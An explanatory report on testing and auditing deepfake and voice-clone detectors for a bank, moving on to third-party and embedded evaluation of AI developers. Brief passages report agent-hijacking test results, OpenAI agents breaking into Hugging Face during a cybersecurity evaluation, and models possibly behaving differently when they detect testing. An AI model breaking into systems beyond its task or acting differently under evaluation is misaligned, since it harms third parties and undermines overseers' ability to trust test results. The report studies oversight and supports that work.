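*ADD 2023* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that contestants supplied 11,976 of the 33,376 fakes in each round of the 2023 detection test, so the overall error rates depend on their fakes much more than in 2022. The best detector's equal error rate was 11.6% in the first round and 13.1% in the second, but the average for the 26 teams that entered both rounds fell from 34.7% to 31.4%. The genuine recordings also changed between rounds, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from learning about the attacks.

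The newest audio contest, *AT-ADD* (2026), has tasks only for detectors, and its organisers still list unseen generators among the unresolved problems.

#### NIST's generators and discriminators

NIST's GenAI programme also has the two sides compete. In the 2024 pilot, "generator" teams used AI to summarise news articles, and "discriminator" teams tried to tell those summaries from ones written by people. Generators had two rounds and discriminators had three. Although 172 organisations registered, only 14 took part, and three of the six generator teams dropped out after the first round.

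In *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)*, Iyer, Seo and colleagues (2025) found that some generators deceived most discriminators, and some discriminators caught the output of almost every generator. The discriminators generally improved from round to round, though each round used a different test set.

In the detailed results, one discriminator caught essentially every AI summary in seven of one team's submissions and missed essentially every one in two others from the same team. A buyer who had received only one of those nine batches would have concluded that the product was either perfect or worthless. The bank should ask its contractor for several distinct attack methods and report a miss rate for each.

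NIST scheduled new text and image-watermark challenges to launch in October 2026 and lists an audio challenge as upcoming. When the audio challenge runs, the bank should give only limited weight to a vendor's place on the leaderboard, because NIST endorses no team and does not let teams advertise their results as endorsements.

### What repeated attempts do to a low miss rate

A red team's results show how much effort it takes to get an attack through, including the number of attempts. They do not show how often fraudsters will call or what share of next year's attacks will get through.

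Suppose each clone has a 1% chance of getting past the detector, and each try is independent of the others. All of 100 tries fail with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

Most buyers would be delighted with a 1% miss rate, but at that rate a fraudster who calls 300 times has a 95% chance of getting through at least once.

Real tries are seldom independent. A detector normally gives the same clip the same score, apart from small differences in the telephone line, so playing one clip a hundred times is little more than one try. The chance of success also depends on the fraudster's tool. If half of all fraudsters have a tool with a 2% chance per try and the other half have one that never works, the average chance is still 1%, but only 43% of fraudsters will get through in 100 tries.

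The hijacking tests show the same thing. For a set of five malicious tasks, CAISI found an average success rate of 57% on a single attempt and 80% after 25 attempts. If attempts were independent, an attack with a 10% chance per attempt would succeed at least once in 25 attempts 93% of the time, so some of the attacks must have had almost no chance of succeeding however often the testers repeated them.

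A fraudster who notices which clones get further can make the fiftieth attempt much better than the first, so the 63% is a useful reference point but not a forecast.

The bank can also limit the number of tries. If it suspends telephone transfers on an account after three blocked calls, a fraudster with a 1% chance per call has about a 3% chance of robbing that customer. But the fraudster can move on to other customers, and can make over 100 calls by trying 34 accounts. The bank should watch for repeated blocked calls across all its accounts as well as within each one.

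The red team should record both the cost of the first successful attack and the cost of repeating it, because whether the fraud is profitable can depend on both. Suppose the contractor's team needs six working days, at £1,200 a day, to find a method that beats the detector. That costs £7,200, which is more than the £5,000 a fraudster gains from one call. If the same method then works for any customer with an extra hour's work, the fraudster is in profit after the second call. If each new voice takes another six days, the fraudster loses money every time.

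### Attack potential in ISO/IEC 30107-3

The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 gives biometric testers a formal way to report results by attacker effort. It covers presentation attacks, such as playing a recording to a microphone or showing a mask to a camera. The current edition is ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023).

The standard uses attack potential, a measure of the capability that an attack requires, given the attacker's knowledge, skill, resources and motivation. The concept comes from the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying product security. Its evaluators consider how long an attack takes, how expert the attacker must be, and how much knowledge of the product, access and equipment the attack requires. An attack that a novice can carry out in an afternoon with a free app has a low rating, while one that takes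 specialists a month and a copy of the product has a high rating.

Testers then calculate a separate miss rate for each type of attack. For any given level of attack potential, they report the highest miss rate among the types that require that level or less. For the bank's detector, the results might look like this:

| Type of attack | Attack potential | Clips | Missed | Miss rate | Reported for this level |
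|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone with default settings | Low | 100 | 3 | 3% | |
| Clone with a radio playing | Low | 100 | 9 | 9% | 9% |
| Clone adjusted over a week of test calls | Moderate | 100 | 41 | 41% | 41% |
| Clone by specialists with a copy of the detector | High | 100 | 70 | 70% | 70% |

Adding more attack types that are easy to catch would lower the average miss rate, now 31%, but not the reported figures. The 9% is more relevant to a bank that mainly fears casual fraudsters, and the 41% or the 70% to one that has already faced organised gangs.

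A high figure may be due to chance if there are few clips, as with any worst case. The ratings also depend on somebody's judgement. Attacks become easier over time, and a method that needs specialists this year may be available in a free app next year. The bank should therefore record the reasons for each rating, so that it can revise it later without repeating the test.

A certificate under the standard may also cover less than the bank assumes. ISO/IEC limits the scope to attacks at the biometric capture device and excludes the security of the overall system. Playing a voice clone into a telephone's microphone is clearly a presentation attack, but the standard may not apply if the fraudster bypasses the microphone by feeding the clone straight into calling software. A separate ISO/IEC proposal, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, covers the second kind of attack. The bank should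 ask a vendor with a certificate which route the testers used, and have its own red team try both.

### When the red team fails

One can object that a red team is also an unrepresentative sample. The bank's three contractors are not a random selection of fraudsters. They have different skills from fraudsters and work under a deadline and legal constraints. If they fail to beat the detector, they may have lacked talent or time, and a better attacker may succeed soon afterwards.

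Suppose the team makes 300 different clones and the detector blocks them all. Even on the generous assumption that the tries were independent, this result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a 1% chance of success per try. A fraudster with that chance has a 63% probability of getting through at least once in 100 tries. To show with the same confidence that this probability is no more than 5%, the team would need about 5,800 tries without a success. In general, meeting that standard takes about 58 times as many failed tries as the fraudster will make.

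Success is much stronger evidence. If the team gets a convincing clone through on the fourth day, the product can't be harder to beat than four days' work by people like them. But a failure is uninformative only if nobody records what was tried. "The red team found no weaknesses" could describe an afternoon or a year, whereas a record like the following gives the bank something to compare with the attackers it expects:

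| | What the team records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Working days until the first success or the deadline | No success in 30 person-days |
| Access | What the team could see or use | Whether each call got through, but no scores |
| Skill | Relevant experience and earlier successes | Two speech engineers and a fraud investigator, who had beaten two other detectors |
| Attempts | All tries, including failures, and how many were really different | 2,400 calls with 310 clones, made by nine methods |

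From this record, the bank could conclude that a small, competent team that can see only whether its calls get through will probably need more than a month of combined work to defeat the detector, but it could conclude nothing about a team with a copy of the detector. If the vendor sells the software to anyone who asks, fraudsters may be able to get a copy, so the bank should test that case too. Giving the red team more access than most fraudsters have is also a reasonable way to make up for its having less time, provided the report makes this clear.

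Before the team attacks any product, the bank can check its skill by giving it two days to attack a free detector that others are known to have beaten. If the team fails, a later failure against the products would be very weak evidence that they are hard to defeat, and the bank should find another team. The check costs £7,200 for three people, which is substantial but much less than spending £36,000 on a result that nobody can interpret.

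The objection is also weaker when the bank only wants to compare products. An unrepresentative team can still show that one detector took a day to beat and another took eight, if it had the same access to both. The comparison would be unfair if everyone attacked the products in the same order, because the testers would use what they learned from earlier products on later ones. With three products and three testers, each tester can start with a different product and rotate. The testers should keep their methods to themselves until the last day, then try every successful clone on all three detectors.

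## Retesting after the contract is signed

A red team's record describes one version of a detector and the attacks the team tried over a few weeks. After the bank signs a contract, the vendor keeps changing the product and fraudsters keep changing their tools, so the results that justified the purchase gradually go out of date.

### How often to retest

Suppose the bank buys the second vendor's detector, which missed 2% of clones in the test before the award. Each month, fraudsters then move another 3% of all attacks to tools whose clones get past the detector half the time. Each attack that moves goes from a 2% chance of getting through to a 50% chance, so the miss rate rises every month by

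3% × (50% − 2%) = 1.44 percentage points

If the bank can accept a miss rate of at most 10%, the detector would pass that limit after about five and a half months (8 percentage points ÷ 1.44 points a month). If the bank waited a year to retest, the miss rate would be 19.3%, and the detector would have been over the limit for more than six months. At ten clones a day, it would have let through about 90 more clones in that time than at a 10% miss rate. At £5,000 each, those clones would cost the bank about £450,000, twelve times the red team's fee.

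The 3% is invented, and the delay depends heavily on it:

| Attacks moving to new tools each month | Months until the miss rate passes 10% | Delay with quarterly tests | Delay with twice-yearly tests | Delay with annual tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.3 | 0.7 months | 3.7 months | 3.7 months |
| 3% | 5.6 | 0.4 months | 0.4 months | 6.4 months |
| 4% | 4.2 | 1.8 months | 1.8 months | 7.8 months |
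| 6% | 2.8 | 0.2 months | 3.2 months | 9.2 months |

Twice-yearly tests match quarterly ones in the middle two rows only because the miss rate there happens to pass 10% between months three and six. The bank doesn't know its own rate of change at first, so it makes sense to start with quarterly tests and test less often if little changes.

These delays assume that the first test after the miss rate passes the ceiling detects the problem, but it may not. At month six the true miss rate is 10.6%, and if the team tests 300 clones, the detector has only about a 60% chance of missing more than 30. At month nine, when the true rate is 15%, the chance is about 99%. The test at month three would have shown a miss rate of roughly 6%, three times the rate at award, and the bank should treat that as a warning.

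The retest also has to include clones from tools that have appeared since the last test. If the team reran its original 600 clones on an unchanged detector, the miss rate would still be 2% after a year. The team also needs to estimate from the fraud files how often fraudsters use each new tool.

### Terms to put in the contract

A vendor may refuse all this once the bank has signed, so the bank should negotiate it beforehand. The table lists five terms and how strongly OMB asks federal agencies for something similar in M-25-22.

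| Term | What the bank could ask for | Status in M-25-22 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on the buyer's schedule | A test every quarter, and another whenever the bank suspects a failure | Required, "e.g., on a quarterly or biannual basis" |
| Notice of new versions | Two weeks' notice, with a version number and a list of changes | Agencies should consider it |
| Performance floor | No more than 10% of clones missed and 1.5% of genuine calls flagged, at one agreed threshold | Encouraged |
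| Return to an earlier version | The last version that passed, restored within two working days | Encouraged |
| Exit | A right to leave after two failed tests in a row, taking all recordings and scores | Protection against lock-in required; criteria for ending use where practicable |

OMB also requires vendors to give agencies the access and time they need to run independent tests on data the agencies define. But an agency could meet all these requirements and still have no remedy if the detector fails, because the floor and the return to an earlier version are optional. For a product that faces adaptive attackers, the bank should insist on both.

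A floor is hard to enforce unless the contract specifies how the bank will choose the test clips. Otherwise the vendor can object that the bank picked clips made with unusually difficult tools. The contract could require the bank to include every tool found in the last quarter's fraud files, weight each by the number of campaigns that used it, and report results for newly released tools separately.

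The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are weaker on timing but stronger on remedies. They are a working document for public bodies, which the Commission has not adopted as its official position. They allow an audit once per calendar year or after a "substantial modification", which means an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Routine retraining might not qualify, and a change in the fraudsters' tools would not, because the product itself would be the same. In the example, a buyer limited to an annual audit could be more than six months late.

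If an audit finds a fault, the supplier must fix it by a reasonable deadline that the buyer sets, or the supplier is automatically in default. An annex records the required accuracy. The buyer pays the auditor. It also pays the supplier a reasonable fee for its time, unless the audit shows that the supplier broke the contract. According to IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, the lighter version of the clauses lacks these detailed audit terms.

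Parts of GSA's October clause for language models would also be worth copying. Will reports that contractors must disclose any material change that degrades performance within seven days, and that the government may suspend use at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem. GSA also capped what a contractor owes for decommissioning after a termination for cause at 25% of the order. A buyer with high switching costs might want a higher cap. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause overrides conflicting commercial terms, including click-through agreements. A bank needs the same protection if a vendor's standard terms restrict testing.

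Banks in the EU are in a stronger position because of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers financial firms' technology suppliers. Where a service supports a critical or important function, the contract should give the bank rights of access, inspection and audit. It should also allow an exit with a transition period, as *Preamble 71 To 80, Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)* sets out. The text in Advisera's *Article 30* includes a right to monitor the supplier's performance continuously. It also lets the parties agree on other forms of assurance if an inspection would affect other clients' rights. A vendor that serves many banks from the same servers might use this provision to offer a certificate instead of a test.

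### Missed attacks leave no label

The bank still needs quarterly tests even though it can watch the detector at work every day, because it only investigates the calls that the detector flags. If a clone gets through, the bank records an ordinary call from a customer.

In a month with 300,000 calls and 300 clones, about 297,000 calls raise no alarm. Those calls include six missed clones if the miss rate is 2%, and 58 if it is 19.3%. A reviewer who listened to 1,000 of them, chosen at random, would most likely find no clones in either case. The alarms hardly help to distinguish the two miss rates, since nearly all of them are false under both.

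The bank can recover some of the missing labels by storing calls and rescoring them with later detectors. Suppose the vendor releases a version in June that can detect a tool fraudsters have used since March. Rescoring the last three months' calls may turn up clones that the old version missed. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the new version would also flag about 9,000 genuine calls, so the team would need to set a much stricter threshold or check only the flagged calls that led to a payment to a new account. Data protection law may limit how long the bank can keep the recordings.

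Rescoring can't find clones that the new version misses too. A rival vendor's detector may find some of them, and the overlap between the two detectors' lists gives a rough idea of how many remain, much as ecologists estimate animal populations. If one detector finds 80 clones, the other finds 60, and 48 are on both lists, the estimated total is 80 × 60 ÷ 48 = 100, and the two together have found 92. The estimate assumes that the detectors miss clones independently. Detectors trained on similar data probably share blind spots, so the true total is likely to be higher.

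The team can also look up the score that each confirmed fraud call received. A score just below the threshold suggests that a small adjustment might have stopped the fraud, while a score near zero suggests that the detector doesn't recognise the tool at all. This requires a log of every score, with the product version and threshold at the time. The European Commission clauses require the supplier to keep such logs for the whole contract and hand them over at the end, with real-time access as an option.

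Traced frauds also give a lower limit on the miss rate. Suppose that in one quarter the detector correctly flags 810 clones, and the bank later traces 30 frauds to clones the detector passed. The miss rate is at least 30 ÷ 840, or 3.6%. If those 30 are only a third of the successful frauds, the detector missed 90 clones, and the rate is 90 ÷ 900, or 10%. Some customers take months to notice a theft, so the bank should recalculate the rate for past quarters as complaints arrive.

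The third remedy is to plant known fakes. Staff can call the bank with clones of their own voices, using dummy accounts that look ordinary to the vendor and the call handlers. These calls are already labelled as fake, and they test the whole process, including whether anyone acts on an alarm. But staff choose the cloning tools, so planted calls have the same gaps as the test collection.

### How a reused collection wears out

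Reusing the same clips every quarter would be cheaper, but the scores become less trustworthy each time. Even a vendor that never hears the clips will gradually fit its product to them if it keeps whichever changes improve its score.

Suppose a vendor tries 20 versions on the same 300 clones, and each has a true miss rate of 10%. If their errors are independent, the best version will have a measured miss rate of about 7% by luck. Similar versions tend to make similar errors, so the real effect would be smaller, but further rounds of selection can add to it.

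In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated the problem with artificial data. They made 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random numbers and a random label, and held back half as a test set, or holdout. They kept the numbers that seemed to predict the label in both halves, combined the 500 strongest into a classifier, and tested it on the same holdout. The classifier was over 63% accurate, although nothing can predict a random label more than 50% of the time. Because they had already used the holdout to choose the numbers, the classifier had fitted chance patterns in it.

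Someone can cheat using only the scores. *The Ladder* (2015) tests an attack on a contest leaderboard with 4,000 hidden labels, in which the attacker submits random answers and combines the sets that happened to score well. With only 300 clips, an attacker could submit 100 sets of random answers, reverse those that scored below half, and take a majority vote. They would get about 68% of the labels right without listening to any of the clips.

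The paper's remedy is to publish a new score only when an entry clearly beats the previous best. This helps, but *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 would take about a million examples, though the method may do better in practice. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that still works against this method. It tracks which change produced each newly published score.

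Dwork and colleagues propose Thresholdout, which compares a result on the training data with the result on the holdout. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they are close. Otherwise the analyst gets the holdout result with random noise added, which uses up part of a fixed budget. The proof holds wherever the first estimate comes from, not just when it comes from training data, so the bank could ask the vendor to predict its miss rate before each test. If the prediction is within, say, four percentage points of the measured rate, the bank only confirms it.

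An even simpler approach is for the bank to report only "pass" or "fail". Suppose a version passes if it misses no more than 30 of 300 clones. A version whose true miss rate is 20% has about two chances in a million of passing by luck. After 12 tests, the vendor has seen one of at most 4,096 (2¹²) possible sequences of answers. Dwork and colleagues show that reacting to those answers can multiply the chance of a lucky pass by at most that number, which limits it to about 1%. If the bank instead reported the exact number of misses, the limit would exceed 100% after three tests and guarantee nothing.

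The calculation treats the clips as independent draws, which clones from a few tools are not, so the real protection is weaker. It also assumes that the vendor gets no other information about the clips. With those limits in mind, the bank could adopt these rules:

- If the product runs on the vendor's servers, use each clip in only one scored test, because the vendor could keep a copy.
- If the bank runs the software itself, report only a pass or a fail, and replace the clips after a year or a second failure, whichever comes first. A failure tells the vendor more than a pass it expected.
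- If the vendor needs examples to fix a fault, hand over some clips and retire them. Test the repair on other speakers and scripts.
- Make some of the replacements with old tools, since fraudsters may go back to them.
- Keep one set that no vendor's product has processed, and use it only when deciding whether to renew.

Each quarter, the team can make a few new clips with the same tools and compare the detector's miss rates on the new and reused clips. If it misses 3% of the reused clips and 9% of the new ones, and there are enough of each to rule out chance, the reused clips are probably no longer a good measure of how well the detector handles new clips. The team can still use them to check whether an update has made the detector worse at catching old attacks.

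### A detector built for continual updating

Some vendors now market frequent updates as a way to handle new generators. One example is the image and video detector that Miyachi and Uys evaluated for their own company, BitMind. It comes from an open competition in which some participants supply fakes and others submit detectors. Suppliers earn more when the current detectors miss their fakes, and the best detector in each round wins the whole prize. New fakes enter the competition about every four hours. BitMind extends the winning design and releases it as a dated version, which stays fixed until the next release.

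Miyachi and Uys tested three versions on the same recent fakes, matched with genuine items. The figures are AUCs:

| Version | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|
| 7 November 2025 | 0.842 | 0.864 |
| January 2026 | 0.891 | 0.904 |
| 15 April 2026 | 0.902 | 0.936 |

The November version was not trained on output from any of the generators in this test, but the later versions were trained on other output from the same families. The improvement therefore shows how quickly the company catches up with new generators, but it is weak evidence of how well the April version would do on the next new generator. The versions may also differ in design, and Miyachi and Uys did not test how much of the gain came from newer training data.

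In a second test, the April version flagged 92.3% of 16,068 fake images and 80.0% of 17,039 fake videos, all made more than two months after its release. Detection stayed roughly level over the three weeks covered, which is too short a period to measure decay. Some of the fakes may also have come from generators that were not new.

This second test also included no genuine items, so it gives no false alarm rate. Miyachi and Uys report that, at the same threshold, the video detector had wrongly flagged 59 of 429 genuine clips from Deepfake-Eval-2024, or about 14%. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, it caught only 24% of the fake videos in that collection. They did not evaluate BitMind's separate audio detector, so the bank can't use these results to predict how well that detector would catch cloned voices.

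BitMind has published its testing software but not the detector. Its online service ran the April version when the paper came out, so outsiders could check the results then, but anyone who tests the service after an update is measuring a different version. A bank would have the same problem with any vendor that updates often. Even if it tested carefully every quarter, it could be using an untested version within days of a test.

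If the vendor lets the bank install each update itself, the bank can run an automatic pass-or-fail check first. With 52 weekly updates and no more than two failures, there are only 1,379 possible sequences of answers. By the same reasoning as before, a version that really misses 20% of such clones would have at most about a 0.3% chance of passing. The check would catch an update that had broken something, but it would cover only the tools already in the collection, so the bank would still need the quarterly test, with clones from new tools, to find out whether the updates were keeping up with the fraudsters.

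## What this means for third-party audits of AI systems

Few buyers can keep up with weekly updates on their own, and fifty banks would waste effort by repeating the same test. An outside auditor could do the work once for all of them. Suppose the first vendor, which lost the bank's contract to the second, hires an audit firm to examine its detector and plans to show the firm's opinion to every bank it approaches. The firm is competent, owns no shares in the vendor and reports exactly what it finds.

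In the bank's own test, this detector missed 2% of clones at a threshold of 0.5 and flagged 2% of genuine calls at a threshold of 0.7. The vendor could ask the auditor to confirm only those two figures. Both are correct, so the auditor would confirm them. But no customer could get both error rates at once, because the detector flagged 5% of genuine calls at 0.5 and missed 5% of clones at 0.7.

The vendor could also shape the result by supplying the examples. If it hands over 600 clones made with the same tools as the clones in its training data, the auditor can check every label and recount every miss without learning how well the system detects clones made with new ones. Or the vendor could submit its largest, slowest model when most customers run a faster, weaker one. An auditor's independence makes false reporting less likely, but it doesn't change which attacks are in the test. A bank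 that receives such an opinion should ask who chose the claims, the examples, the version and the threshold, as well as who paid the auditor.

### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City already requires audits of one kind of AI system, software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces this requirement, Local Law 144. According to the department's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), an employer may not use such a tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices.

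The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, the share of one group that the tool selects divided by the share for the group it selects most often. Auditors normally calculate it from historical data, meaning records of how the tool has treated real applicants. The records don't all have to come from the employer that relies on the audit, and the final rule clarifies when an employer may use an audit based on other employers' data, as National Law Review notes. In an invented case, the choice makes a large difference:

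| Source of the records | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four other employers | 1,000 of 4,000 (25%) | 1,000 of 4,000 (25%) | 1.00 |
| This employer | 75 of 500 (15%) | 125 of 500 (25%) | 0.60 |
| All five together | 1,075 of 4,500 (23.9%) | 1,125 of 4,500 (25%) | 0.96 |

The tool is the same in every row and the auditor has made no mistake, but the pooled figure of 0.96 would mislead a woman applying to this employer.

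If there are too few historical records for a statistically significant audit, the employer may rely on one that uses test data. The published summary must then explain why and describe how the data was generated and obtained, according to the law firm Seyfarth. Whoever invents the applicants has a lot of influence over the result. If they give the men and women identical work histories, for example, the audit will miss any disadvantage that comes from career breaks. The required description at least lets readers notice this, and buyers of detectors would benefit from the same disclosure.

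Job applicants do react to screening software, perhaps by filling their CVs with keywords, but nobody gains by making the impact ratio wrong. Last year's applicants are usually a fair sample of next year's, so the impact ratio is more like the bank's false alarm rate than its miss rate. An annual audit of past records can therefore be adequate for a hiring tool, but it would be a poor model for auditing a fraud detector, because fraudsters have a reason to abandon the attacks on record.

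### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Clients can also affect whether auditors report honestly, and there is good experimental evidence on how much. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked for two years with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit from a firm they chose and paid themselves.

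The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants still shopped around for auditors, and paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average. That was less than it should have cost to visit three times, take the samples and have a laboratory analyse them, so Duflo and colleagues infer that auditors often didn't take all the measurements.

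The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers put 233 of them, according to 3ie, a body that helped to fund the study, into a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits backchecks.
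- From the second year, auditors' pay depended partly on how well their readings agreed with the backchecks.

The other plants kept the old system, and backchecks on a sample of them showed that 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, false reports of compliance were 23 percentage points less common, a fall of about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they made fewer false reports under the new one, so the improvement didn't come merely from bringing in more honest people. The plants under the new system also cut their pollution, especially the dirtiest ones.

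The four changes took effect together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Evidence from outside the randomised comparison suggests that paying for accuracy helped independently of the other three.

The payment problem that Duflo and colleagues found among factories in Gujarat does seem to carry over to AI, though they warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. A vendor that hires and pays its auditor, and can switch to another next year, has the same hold over the auditor as those factories had. Vendors of voice detectors could instead pay into a pool run by a banking association, which would assign auditors at random. The study's finding about prices is also useful, because an audit opinion that sells for £5,000 can't include the work of a £36,000 red team.

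Random assignment would be harder to copy for the most advanced AI systems. The few organisations that can evaluate them tend to have different specialities, so a random draw could easily send a biology question to a team that studies software agents. Backchecks are also a weaker deterrent when there are few audits. If each false report has an independent one-in-five chance of being checked, an auditor who files ten has an 89% chance of having at least one checked (1 − 0.8¹⁰), compared with 49% for an auditor who files three.

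Backchecks also need something that a second team can measure again. In Gujarat, the second team measured the same pollutant at the same place. A second team can likewise replay a successful attack on an AI system. But if one auditor reports thirty days of failed attacks and the checkers succeed on their second day, the first team may have been lazy, or the checkers may have been more talented. Checkers could still inspect the first team's logs to see whether it made the attempts it reported. That would catch auditors who skip the work, apparently a common problem in Gujarat.

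The main limit of the comparison with Gujarat is that the reforms there corrected false reports of something auditors could have measured. Once the auditors had a reason to be honest, they only needed to take a sample. Even an honest auditor of a voice detector can't sample the voice clones that will appear next year.

### Access, freedom, time and publication

An auditor can, however, do some things about new attacks that a buyer can't, given enough access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish three kinds. Applied to the bank's case, they would look like this:

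| Kind of access | What the auditor gets | Use in an audit of a voice detector |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The system's outputs for inputs that the auditor chooses | Making test calls and seeing which ones get through |
| White-box | The system's inner workings | Calculating the smallest change that would get a clone past the detector |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documentation, training data, internal test results | Looking up which cloning tools the vendor trained on |

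The last row could solve a problem that the bank had to work around with freeze dates. A vendor that won't give every customer its list of training tools could still show it to one auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. The auditor could then pick tools that aren't on the list instead of guessing from release dates.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that audits need at least black-box access, though some need more. Black-box access yields concrete evidence about the particular system, works the same way for any design, and avoids some of the risks of giving outsiders more access. The paper also describes black-box results as guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. This seems too strong, because it assumes that the auditor tests the version customers use and that the system behaves the same when it can tell it is being tested.

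For the most advanced models, even the version on sale may be the wrong one to test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators have mostly seen models only shortly before release, although some of the worst failures could happen while the company is using a model internally. Its example is from July, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, was preparing to work inside AI companies when it published this. It was therefore also arguing for its own services, but the example is still fair.

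Auditors also need freedom to devise their own tests. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI published four areas and seven principles that it wants outside assessors to work to. A company knows its systems best and can save an auditor weeks by suggesting where to start. But if the auditor may work only in the suggested areas, readers won't learn about weaknesses the company didn't think of or preferred not to list.

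A hurried test tends to make a system look safer than it is. When OpenAI released its o3 and o4-mini models in April 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, said it had had relatively little time to test them. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR expected that the model would have performed better with more testing effort.

The right to publish has changed most. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the contracts it was using a year ago. Assessors needed OpenAI's written approval to publish anything, and OpenAI said it approved reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Under the contracts, both the assessors' own work and the contract terms counted as OpenAI's confidential information, so assessors couldn't freely tell readers about the restrictions on their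 work.

It also offered to pay all its assessors and never made payment depend on the results, which rules out the most direct kind of pressure. But Gujarat's auditors had reason to report false readings even without a bonus, because they wanted the plant to hire them again the following year.

### Arrangements in late 2026

#### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, but the company can remove non-public information from what they publish.

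The first results appeared three weeks later in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, and added that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Readers can therefore see roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

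There is some reason to do so. On the same day, METR published a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An auditor that only wanted to please its host would probably have left that out. Still, one disagreement is weak evidence, particularly when the auditor agrees with the company on the main question.

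METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. So the Gujarat problem of fees doesn't arise directly, but an organisation that depends on access may be nearly as reluctant to lose it as a commercial firm is to lose a client. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, raises this objection and two others: METR has too few staff, and some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, as METR acknowledges. Gyges's conclusion that METR can't be a meaningful check at all goes too far, because METR's published disagreement already tells the public more than Anthropic's own report would have. But the comparison with a bank regulator, which a bank can't ask to leave, is fair.

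Anthropic has also chosen a commercial evaluator, the consultancy Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic expects both companies to invest at least $1 billion each in evaluation capacity over five years. It also acknowledges that nobody has yet settled how to fund independent evaluation or set standards for evaluators' access and reporting. A joint investment by the auditor and the company it audits is very different from Gujarat's central pool.

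#### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations that will work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their terms differ, and two have described theirs in some detail.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests that OpenAI uses to find deception and similar behaviour in its models. Transluce is a nonprofit and accepts no payment for the pilot. It can ask for more access during the review, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and also approves the individual staff. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Any auditor could adopt this practice, which is useful and takes little effort.

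The most important restriction is that Transluce may publish results only for released models, although it will also study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. If Apollo Research is right that serious failures can come well before release, the public will learn nothing from this pilot about the models where those failures would occur. The complete findings will still go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone other than the company's managers will read them.

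Apollo Research has more time. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for attempts by models to undermine their developers' control. OpenAI has agreed that the team can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which last year's contract terms would have made difficult. Under further terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or the team can establish it another way.

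| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Agreed for each part of the work | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Non-public information | Confidential information, and unconfirmed statements by staff | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |

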